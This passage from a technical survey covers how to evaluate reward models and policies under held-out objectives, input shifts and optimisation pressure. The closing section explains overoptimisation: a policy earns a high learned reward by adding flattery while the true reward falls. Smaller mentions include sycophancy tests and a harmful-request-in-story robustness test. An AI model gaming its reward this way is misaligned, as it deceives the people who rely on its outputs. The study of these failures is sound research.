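The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller. For the delivery robot, m is 1.5 and ε is 0.46, so even the tighter version allows a perfect model to lose 1.4, but the actual loss was 0.5. Least squares minimises the average squared error rather than the largest error, so an evaluator should report both.

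### Running the policy and finding the source of the loss

If a policy earns 300 out of 1,000 over a full episode, the evaluator can't tell from that return alone what went wrong. In a simulator, the evaluator can look for the cause by running four policies, each differing from the previous one in a single component.

| Policy | How it chooses each action |
|---|---|
| Model | Highest score from the model's predicted effects and the fitted weights |
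| True features | Highest score from simulated feature totals and the fitted weights |
| True reward | Highest simulated total of the native reward over the same 12 steps |
| Trained policy | Whatever it learned by training directly on the native reward |

The gap in return between "model" and "true features" comes from prediction error, and the gap between "true features" and "true reward" comes from projection error. The remaining gap, between "true reward" and "trained policy", comes from looking only 12 steps ahead, assuming random behaviour afterwards, and choosing from a short list of actions. A gap can be negative because two errors sometimes cancel. With five candidates, each simulated policy needs about 60,000 extra steps per episode, which takes little compute for bodies like these.

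If every possible action is within distance c of some candidate on the short list, and the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, then choosing only from the list lowers the value by at most Lc per decision. Chen and colleagues prove this but don't estimate L for their bodies.

Small losses also add up over an episode. Suppose that in every state the model's choice is worth at most b less than the best candidate, with values computed over an unlimited horizon. The return from following the model at every step then falls short of the continuation policy's value by at most b + γb + γ²b + …, which is 20b when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

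### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Papers on zero-shot reinforcement learning (section 2) routinely report native returns. Their methods learn a policy for each weighting z instead of using one fixed continuation policy. The network ψ(s, a, z) predicts the successor features of policy z, which always takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. Given a native reward, the system finds z by least squares and follows the corresponding policy. If learning were exact, that policy would be optimal for any reward in the span of the features.

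The forward-backward method, or FB, learns its features at the same time. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy z. FB approximates it as

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where F and B are networks that output d numbers each and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The value of an action under a reward r is then

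Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

≈ F(s, a, z)·E[B(s′) r(s′)].

The average on the right gives z for the new reward. An evaluator can put any reward into this formula, but z has only d numbers, so FB is exact only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. The projection error remains for rewards outside that family.

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten ways of choosing features for the successor-feature method. They used 13 tasks: four each for Walker, Cheetah and a four-legged body, plus a maze with 20 goals. The training data came from three exploration algorithms (RND, APS and Proto) run without any task reward. The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm, trained on the same data with each task's own reward included. FB reached 81% of TD3's return on average, and 85% on the RND data. The next best method reached 74% using Laplacian features, which change slowly along a trajectory.

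Touati and colleagues tuned their settings by hand on Walker with the RND data and reused them everywhere except in the maze, so the Walker results with RND data are a less independent test than the rest. The percentages can also mislead when the comparison policy, TD3, does badly. TD3 failed on the four-legged body with the Proto data, and dividing by its low returns made one of the weaker methods look very good.

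The individual returns are easier to interpret. The table shows returns on two Cheetah tasks for FB and for *inverse-model features*, which come from training a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. Cheetah Walk has the same kind of reward as Cheetah Run, but the reward reaches its cap at 2 metres per second.

| Data | FB, walk | FB, run | Inverse-model, walk | Inverse-model, run |
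|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 844 | 267 | 928 | 432 |
| Proto | 908 | 210 | 961 | 333 |
| RND | 827 | 247 | 401 | 96 |

A body moving forward at a steady 2 metres per second would score 1,000 on Cheetah Walk and 200 on Cheetah Run, so FB could look good at walking and poor at running while moving at similar speeds in both. Its average of 241 on Cheetah Run corresponds to roughly 2.4 metres per second. With the same body and reward, the inverse-model features clearly beat FB on two datasets and lose badly on the third. An evaluator with only the RND data would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which features suit Cheetah.

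On Walker Walk, FB earned 817, 917 and 760 with the three datasets. In the ranking test, no model chose the right Walker action much more than 31% of the time. FB's returns show that a system can learn to make Walker walk without having seen the walking reward, so the body's physics alone can't explain the poor rankings. They don't show that FB would rank Walker's actions well, because the two experiments differ in their features, training data, policies and added noise.

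### When a poor fit still gives a good policy

The maze results show how much the features matter. The coordinates (x, y) fully specify a point's location, but a reward of the form ax + by always increases towards one side of the maze, so it can't peak at a goal inside. Several methods had little reason to learn anything beyond position, and they failed. With the RND data, the return was 4 with autoencoder features, 710 with FB and 707 with Laplacian features.

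Better features don't have to fit the reward closely. Touati and colleagues consider n states arranged in a circle, where each action moves one place left or right. Two features, cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n), are enough to reach any goal g by the shortest route. A weighted sum of them gives the reward cos(2π(s − g)/n), which increases along the shortest route to g and is highest there.

If we regress the original reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, on these two features, we get this direction. The reward's variance is (n − 1)/n² and the fit accounts for 2/n², so it explains a share of 2/(n − 1). With 101 states that is only 2%, yet the resulting policy is optimal. The delivery robot's fit explained 48% and led to the wrong action. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor predictor of the return, and we can only find out how much the residual affects the return by running the policy.

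### Training on linear rewards alone

Frans and colleagues represent rewards without using the linear form. Their method, functional reward encoding (FRE), uses a transformer to compress 32 states and their rewards into a short code. A decoder has to predict the rewards of other states from this code, so that the code captures the reward function and not just the 32 examples. A policy then learns to act well for any code. The training rewards are an equal mixture of rewards for reaching random goals, random linear rewards and rewards computed by small random neural networks.

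The comparison included a simulated four-legged "ant" robot in a maze, Walker, Cheetah, and a robot arm with seven kitchen jobs, such as opening a microwave. Scores run from 0 to 100. "SF" is a successor-feature method with inverse-model features.

| Tasks | FRE | FB | SF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, reaching goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Ant, moving in a given direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Cheetah, reaching goals | 58 | 1 | 0 |
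| Cheetah, native speed tasks | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| Walker, native speed tasks | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Kitchen jobs | 66 | 3 | 1 |

FRE averaged 57 over all tasks, against 24 for FB and 18 for SF. But FB did far better than FRE on the native speed tasks, so a different selection of tasks could have reversed their order. The methods also used different code and different underlying learning algorithms, so it's hard to attribute the gaps to how each method represents rewards. FB and SF received 5,120 labelled states per task, so FRE's lead didn't come from having more information about the reward.

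In a second experiment, which bears directly on held-out linear directions, Frans and colleagues trained versions of FRE, each on one kind of reward, and tested them on the ant tasks.

| Training rewards | Goals | Directions | Designed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Random networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 65.4 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

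The version trained only on linear rewards did as well as the full mixture at moving in a given direction, a task whose reward is close to linear in velocity. It scored 6 at reaching goals, compared with 66 for the version trained on goals. Evaluators who tested only on directions would have missed this gap.

Part of this failure may have a simpler cause. The researchers removed the ant's position from the linear training rewards because its large scale made training unstable, so this version was never trained on a reward that depended directly on that position. It still did reasonably well on the designed paths, which include moving in a loop and following a central corridor. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with the position rescaled instead of removed.

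The choice of training rewards has also affected native returns in more recent work, such as Bendib and colleagues' experiments with directions drawn from recorded behaviour (section 2).

### Scoring and training on unseen robot tasks

The same distinction applies to reward models for robots. Suppose a developer trains a model to score camera images by how close a robot is to finishing a job described in words. To test the model on an unseen job, such as closing a drawer, the evaluator leaves every recording of that job out of the training data. The evaluator can then measure whether the model ranks images or attempts correctly. The evaluator can also measure whether a robot that trains on the model's scores learns to close the drawer, as judged by a sensor or a person.

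A model can rank perfectly and still be useless for training. Suppose it scores a drawer at 0.1 when it is 10% closed, 0.2 when it is 20% closed and so on, and the episode ends when the drawer shuts or after 50 steps. A robot that closes the drawer by 10% per step collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. A robot that stops at 90% and waits collects 4.5 in the first nine steps and 0.9 in each of the other 41, for a total of 41.4. If the developer instead rewards the *increase* in the score, closing the drawer earns 1.0 and stopping at 90% earns 0.9. The model's rankings are the same in both setups, so a ranking test can't show which one works.

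Conversely, a policy can fail even when the learned reward is correct. Evaluators can see this with FRE because its decoder predicts a reward for every state. In ant maze examples, Frans and colleagues found that the predicted rewards were approximately right, but some runs failed when the ant reached states unlike those in the training data. A better reward model wouldn't fix such a failure. Evaluators can check for it by training one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with the same data and algorithm. If both fail, the learned reward is probably not the main problem.

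Each unseen job should count as one case, no matter how many attempts the evaluator records. More attempts can't make up for having few jobs, just as extra states couldn't make up for having few directions in the control tasks.

### What native returns miss

Native tasks cover very few of the possible objectives. Cheetah has 17 features, but all four Cheetah tasks in Touati and colleagues' comparison reward speed, two forwards and two backwards. Apart from the caps and floors, they test a single direction and its reverse. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds only one more direction and its reverse, with forward and backward flips that reward angular momentum of at least 5. A model could predict the front foot's movement badly and still score almost as well on all of these tasks, whereas nearly every random direction would give weight to the foot's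 joints.

People also choose native tasks because they are recognisable and learnable. Keeping the torso low while moving slowly backwards is a good test of a predictive model, but it's unlikely to appear in a standard collection. Each new native task needs a designer to write a reward and check that it produces the intended behaviour.

A return also adds up the reward over a whole episode, so very different behaviour can earn the same score. A Walker that stands perfectly still earns about 167 out of 1,000 on Walker Walk. In Cartpole, a policy that keeps spinning the pole near the centre of the track can earn about 250 without ever balancing it. The pole is upright half the time on average, and the speed factor removes only half of the remaining reward. An evaluator who saw only the return might think the policy had partly learned the task.

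Finding the cause of a failure takes further measurements. In the maze, Touati and colleagues examined the learned features and found that, for the methods that failed, about a third or fewer of the feature dimensions varied more than negligibly. For the four-legged body, TD3's poor return suggested that the Proto data was the problem. Failures on a ranking test are easier to diagnose because the evaluator can look up the state, the weighting and the two actions that the model misranked.

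## Adding shifts in inputs and environment

A held-out direction changes only the objective, but in deployment the inputs and environment can change at the same time. A warehouse manager who switches a delivery robot's priority from speed to using fewer resources may also carpet the floor that month, and new chatbot users bring different questions as well as different preferences. To find out how well a model performs under these changes, an evaluator has to test them separately and then together.

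### What can change between training and use

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possible changes by the part of the interaction they affect. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

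Here s is the state, o is what the agent observes of it, a is the action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. The bar means "given", so p(o | s) is the probability of an observation given the state. A shift is a change in one or more of the five factors, either between training and use or while the agent is running. The factor p(s) matters only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), produce every later state.

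The factor p(a | s, o) describes the policy. Wibowo and colleagues count a change there as a shift only if it comes from how the policy runs, such as lower numerical precision or different hardware, and not from learning. This rule suits evaluating a policy, but it leaves out changes that matter for reward models, which take responses as inputs. If another language model writes the responses, or the policy in training starts to write differently, the reward model has to score unfamiliar text. The table therefore adds a row for the actions or responses to be scored. Its language-model column extends the taxonomy by analogy.

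| What changes | Delivery robot | Language model | Held-out direction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | It enters the aisle at speed 3 | Prompts cover new topics | Fixed |
| Observations | Its speed sensor reads 10% high | The same text arrives with typos | Fixed |
| Running of the policy | A cheaper chip rounds its throttle commands | A compressed copy writes the responses | Fixed |
| Dynamics | Carpet replaces the smooth floor | Users react differently to the same answer | Fixed |
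| Actions or responses to be scored | It gets a new throttle setting | Another model writes the responses | Fixed |
| Reward | Thrifty replaces hurried | A new person judges | Varied |

Chen and colleagues test on new states but keep the rest of their set-up the same. Their test also covers only part of the last row, because new weightings can't add features.

Good results for one row are weak evidence about the others. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse scores from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that act on camera images. On its robot-hand tasks, two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, both succeeded almost 90% of the time in training, according to estimates from the published learning curves. After the hardest change to the scene's colours, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. But after the hardest change to the camera view, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. An evaluator who had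 tested only new colours would have picked PIE-G, the worse choice for a robot whose camera might move.

A single row of the taxonomy can contain very different changes. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA earned a return of 98 under mild changes in weather and light, slightly more than its training return of about 90, but only 3 on unfamiliar road layouts. The taxonomy classes both as changes to the starting state. Similarly, another benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, tests reward changes by adding random noise to the training rewards, which is quite different from setting a new objective. Agents trained on the noisy rewards earned 10 to 18% more than the baseline when evaluated without noise.

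Monitoring the inputs won't always reveal a shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, even though both its starting states and the way the camera shows them have changed.

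### The same preference in different words

The simplest input test for a reward model changes the text in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, some imitate everyday noise, such as typos, and some target code, mathematics or safety. It tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of these models before and after seven of the transformations. The starting accuracies differ because each transformation applies only to some of the examples.

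| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
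| "Bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Harmful request inside a story about an amoral chatbot | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

The two rows with code comments show when a transformation damages a ranking. The word "bad" can reverse the order of two programs if it appears only on the correct one, and for the Skywork-Reward model it usually did. If the word lowers both programs' scores by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so a ranking test can miss large changes in the scores. Wu and colleagues found such changes even for some transformations that barely affected accuracy.

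The mathematics row reflects a flaw in RewardBench, the original benchmark, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. A reward model can therefore do well using the format alone. When the formats were swapped, the Skywork-Reward model dropped 22 points, so it had probably relied on this cue, while InternLM2 did not drop at all. Among the seven models that output a score directly, 18 of the 28 transformations changed which one was most accurate.

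Some of the lost accuracy may come from the transformations themselves. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. If a paraphrase accidentally corrects the worse response, the original label becomes wrong, and a good reward model is marked down for disagreeing with it. This can't explain the result for look-alike characters, since a reader sees practically the same text.

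Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response y with a human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α set to 10. On ordinary chat examples, accuracy after the transformations rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, although accuracy on the untransformed examples fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The method also helped against transformations unlike paraphrasing. On safety examples the average drop shrank from about 9 points to about 6, but only because the new model started lower. Its accuracy after the transformations was 73.1%, against 75.3% for ordinary training. An evaluator should therefore report both accuracies, because a small drop can simply mean that there was less to lose.

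### New prompts, new responses and new annotators

Real input shifts are usually larger than a change of wording. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. They compared explicit reward models, which output a score, with implicit ones from direct preference optimisation. An implicit model's score for a response is β log(π/π_ref), which is β times the log-ratio from section 4.

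The explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well on familiar data, but the explicit model did better on other datasets. It was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on the other datasets. When Gemma-2B, a small language model, was trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, both kinds of reward model scored 70.8% on new examples from that dataset. On the other five datasets, the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. These are small models from 2024, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones, but the method of comparison still works.

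The five-dataset comparison can't show why accuracy fell, because several things changed at once. For example, people labelled the conversation dataset, while GPT-4 labelled two of the test datasets. If GPT-4 would label the same answers differently than people do, part of the drop in accuracy comes from an objective shift.

Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests. For a *prompt shift*, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. For a *response shift*, they kept the prompts and had a newer language model write the responses, with GPT-4 as the judge in both training and testing. The implicit model did worse on both tests, so its weakness doesn't depend on a change of annotators.

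### What reward models pick up from a dataset

New examples from the same dataset are an easy test partly because they share its accidental patterns. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such patterns by training the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and outside it 5 times. For each one they calculated

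average probability of the right choice when the comparison is in training − average probability when it is left out.

If a model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the comparison and 0.6 without it, the difference is 0.3. A large difference means the model had to memorise the comparison. The researchers then examined which properties of the responses and users predicted these differences.

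One of the datasets, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models, and the pair of models being compared was among the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to favour the styles of certain language models, which usually worked because people liked those models more on average. When someone preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models did much worse if they hadn't trained on that comparison.

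In the other dataset, Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators aimed at people with less formal education.

The reward models also relied too heavily on length and compliance. They generalised easily to pairs where people preferred the longer response or the one that did what the user asked, but had to memorise pairs where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

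These findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison was left out only five times. The measured properties explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in the other dataset. Most experiments used a one-billion-parameter language model, though a reduced version of them with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

Still, they matter for the test on held-out people in section 4. If the evaluator splits PRISM's users at random, responses from the same 21 language models appear on both sides of the split. A reward model that judges responses by the style of the language model that wrote them can then do well on people it has never seen. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole groups of users or response models, which removes these shortcuts.

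### Training for a harder mixture

Developers can also try to train a reward model to handle shifts. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) minimise the largest loss over all data distributions within a distance ρ of the training data. In practice, for each small batch of comparisons, their algorithm moves up to a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to those with the highest.

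Suppose a batch of four comparisons has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.25, for an average of 0.6. With ρ = 0.25, the algorithm moves all the weight of the easiest comparison to the hardest, and the average becomes 0.85. With ρ at 0.75 or more, only the hardest comparison counts. Shifting weight this way is risky, since a comparison may have a high loss only because somebody mislabelled it.

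The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on a different dataset, with standard errors from five runs.

| Training | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

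Mandal and colleagues emphasise the gain in reasoning at ρ = 0.2, but it is about 1.9 standard errors of the difference, and the gain in the overall average is about one standard error. The loss on difficult chat is the best supported of the three changes, at 3.5 standard errors. Mandal and colleagues also identified 0.2 as the best setting from these same scores, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

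The algorithm can only reweight comparisons already in the training data. It can prepare a model for a different mixture of familiar prompts, but it can't add Spanish to data that contain none.

### Lacking a capability or failing to apply it

Suppose a reward model trained on English comparisons judges 60% of Spanish comparisons correctly. It may not know enough Spanish to judge the responses, or it may know enough but have learned a rule from the English data that doesn't work in Spanish. The first problem requires a more capable language model, and the second requires different training.

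In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations across 69 distribution shifts, most of them from one kind of instruction to another. They measured capability as the reward model's accuracy after it was also trained on the new kind of instruction. *Elicitation* was the share of the examples within the model's capability that it already judged correctly without this extra training. For example, if training on Spanish raises accuracy only from 60% to 65%, the model mostly lacks the capability, and its elicitation score is roughly 92% (60/65). If training raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, the model had the capability but failed to apply it, and the score is roughly 63% (60/95).

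The measure can overstate a model's capability if the new data contain a shortcut. In the researchers' datasets on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, particular prompts always went with particular answers, and a model could learn this pattern instead. The researchers therefore sometimes measured capability on a version of the data without the shortcut.

Many of the shifts seemed large, such as moving from English to Spanish, from arithmetic to university mathematics, or from ordinary programming to invented variants of Python. Average elicitation on these was 85%. Other shifts tested for specific mistakes, such as favouring common misconceptions or human-like biases, and elicitation on these was only 53%, about the same as guessing. Larger models did better on the first group but not on the second.

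Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favour responses that resemble internet text, rather than to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The two criteria usually give the same answer. The LLaMA models in the study are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reward models. But the result is a good reason to choose input shifts where the intended rule and a likely shortcut give different answers, even if those shifts look less dramatic than a change of language.

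### A two-by-two test

An evaluator can combine objective and input shifts by testing one model under four conditions. In the example below, the familiar objectives are those of people in the training group, and the held-out objectives are those of new people. Familiar inputs are responses from the language models in the training data, and shifted inputs are responses from other language models. **The accuracies are invented.**

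| Invented accuracies | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objectives | 92% | 88% |
| Held-out objectives | 89% | 61% |

Suppose the evaluator requires 80%. The model passes with new people and with new response models, but fails when it meets both. Shifting the inputs alone cost 4 points and shifting the objectives alone cost 3, so if the losses simply added up, the last cell would be 85%. The missing 24 points are the *interaction* between the two shifts:

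(61 − 89) − (88 − 92) = −24.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's model was trained on starts at speed 1 and on a speed-first weighting, (0.98, −0.20), which gives energy little weight. The thrifty weighting, (0.6, −0.8), is held out. At speed 1 the model predicts everything correctly. At speed 3, which was not in the training data, the true successor features are (5, 1) for coasting, (6, 3) for half throttle and (6, 5) for full throttle. The model predicts an energy total of 3 for coasting instead of 1.

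| Objective | Start at speed 1 | Start at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-first | Full throttle, correct | Half throttle, correct |
| Thrifty | Coasts, correct | Half throttle, loses 1.0 |

The error appears only at the new speed, and the speed-first weighting gives energy too little weight for the error to matter. Under the thrifty weighting, coasting is worth 2.2 and half throttle 1.2, but the model predicts only 0.6 for coasting. An input shift can make the prediction of one feature less accurate, and this goes unnoticed until an objective depends on that feature. This can happen even in a model trained without rewards.

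The PRISM data would allow a similar test on real preferences. An evaluator could train on most of the users and on responses from 15 of the 21 language models. If all the models appear equally often, half of the comparisons between different models would involve only those 15, and about 7% would involve only the other six. That 7% would supply the shifted inputs, and the held-out users would supply the second row. The remaining comparisons pair one of the 15 models with one of the six, so the evaluator should leave them out or report them separately.

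When both shifts occur together, the evaluator has to check that the correct answers still hold. A paraphrase may keep the meaning of two responses and still change which one a person prefers. For example, some of Barreto and colleagues' constructed users like adverbs, so a paraphrase that removes adverbs from one response can reverse their choice. A program can recompute the correct answer for constructed users after each transformation, but the evaluator has to ask real people again. In a simulator, the evaluator has to rerun the branches whenever the starting states or dynamics change.

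If the model fails only in the last cell, the check from Clymer and colleagues can help explain why. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on some examples from that cell and tests it on others. If accuracy rises from 61% to about 90%, the model was capable of the task but had learned the wrong rule. If accuracy barely rises, the model may lack the necessary features.

### The case for the narrow test

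Testing objective shifts with fixed inputs isolates one cause of failure, though it can seem unrealistic. If an evaluator gives the robot a thrifty objective and a carpeted floor at the same time and it chooses badly, either change or the combination could have caused the mistake. Changing only the objective lets the evaluator attribute the mistake to that change. The five-dataset comparison by Lin and colleagues combined shifts, so they needed further experiments with a single shift to separate the possible causes.

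The narrow test also takes little work, because new weightings can be tested without new simulations. Changing the floor requires new simulations, and changing the responses requires new judgements. Even if each of the taxonomy's five components either stays the same or shifts in just one way, there are 32 combinations, so no evaluator can test everything.

An evaluator can sensibly start by testing held-out directions on familiar inputs. If the model fails, the evaluator can study the problem without the complications of a new environment. If it passes, the evaluator can add the input shifts that the model's users are most likely to encounter, first one at a time and then together with the held-out objectives. Skipping the combined test would be a mistake, because the model in the invented example passed every earlier test.

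## Training or selecting a policy against the reward model

The input shifts in section 6 came from external changes, such as a new floor or new users, but optimisation also causes a shift. When developers train a policy to earn a high score from a reward model, the policy can raise its score by producing responses that the model scores too highly. A fixed test set may contain very few of these responses, because people collected it without searching for them. The result is *overoptimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

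### Two rewards that agree on the data

Suppose responses have two features, correctness and flattery, each measured relative to its average. In the data they are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for correctness and 0.01 for flattery. People like correct answers and dislike flattery, so the true weights are (1, −1), but the reward model has learned (1, 1). This mistake is easy to make because flattery hardly varies in the data, so the comparisons contain little information about its weight.

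Each reward has variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and their covariance is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so their correlation is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Two normally distributed rewards with correlation ρ rank a random pair the same way with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Here that is about 94%, which would be an excellent test score. But each unit of flattery a policy adds raises the learned reward by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1, so the true reward falls without limit if nothing limits the flattery.

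Whether this happens depends on how developers use the reward model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is safe in this example because responses with learned score L have an average true reward of 0.98L, so picking a higher-scoring response from the same pool always raises the true reward on average. The best of 16 has an expected true reward of about 1.74, compared with 0 for a random response.

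Training can produce responses that aren't in the pool. In this example, the policy maximises the learned reward with a penalty β for moving away from the starting model, as in section 4. The starting model writes responses like those in the data, correctness can't exceed 3, and flattery has no upper limit. The table gives the averages for the best policy at each penalty.

| Penalty β | Correctness | Flattery | Learned reward | True reward |
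|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.10 | 2.96 | 2.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 3.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 13.00 | −7.00 |

With a strong penalty, the policy mostly improves correctness, because the starting model rarely flatters and the penalty discourages behaviour that is rare in that model. Once correctness is close to its maximum, only more flattery can raise the learned reward. The true reward peaks at about 2.8, near β = 0.08, but the learned reward can't be used to locate this peak.

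### Low error and high regret

A reward model can fail like this even if none of its weights are wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers to a prompt is dangerous and worth 0, and the rest are acceptable and worth 1. The reward model scores the dangerous answer at 2 and everything else correctly. Its average error is 0.0002 and it misranks only about 0.02% of random pairs, but a policy that maximises the reward model's score gives the dangerous answer every time.

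*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still produce a bad policy. The paper calls the second case an error-regret mismatch.

If every possible answer has probability at least p in the data, a reward model with average error ε has an error of at most ε/p on any single answer. Choosing the answer it scores highest then loses at most 2ε/p in true reward compared with the best answer. With ten equally likely answers and an average error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. A language model can write so many different answers that p is practically zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

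Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the chatbot example, the dangerous answer scores 1 more than the others. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Best-of-n sampling selects it less often, 0.16% of the time when n = 16 and about 4% when n = 405.

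### Measuring the distance between rewards

An evaluator who knows the true reward can compare it with the learned one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed an early way to do this, the EPIC distance. It has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. For example, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state, shifts every policy's discounted return from a given start by the same amount. EPIC removes such terms by replacing the reward R with

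C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. The added γΦ(s′) cancels against the first term in the average and −Φ(s) against the second. The constants left over cancel as well. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98, as in the flattery example, gives 0.1.

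Gleave and colleagues prove that for finite environments, the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is the factor by which the data must be multiplied to cover every transition at least as often as the optimal policies for the two rewards make it. If a policy always gives an answer that makes up one in 10,000 of the data, K is at least 10,000. The distance would have to be tiny before the bound meant anything.

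Their experiment used a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways and trained new policies on each reward. Two of the four rewards came from AIRL, which learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. The researchers also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Returns are averages over nine runs, and higher is better.

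| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
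| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. The AIRL rewards were apparently good enough on the paths those policies took, but misled a new policy on the paths it tried while learning. A developer who checked only the original policies would have approved both rewards.

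The result for Mirage depended heavily on the test data. On random or expert data, it looked closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, because neither dataset includes the bad spot often. Its flaw showed up only on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

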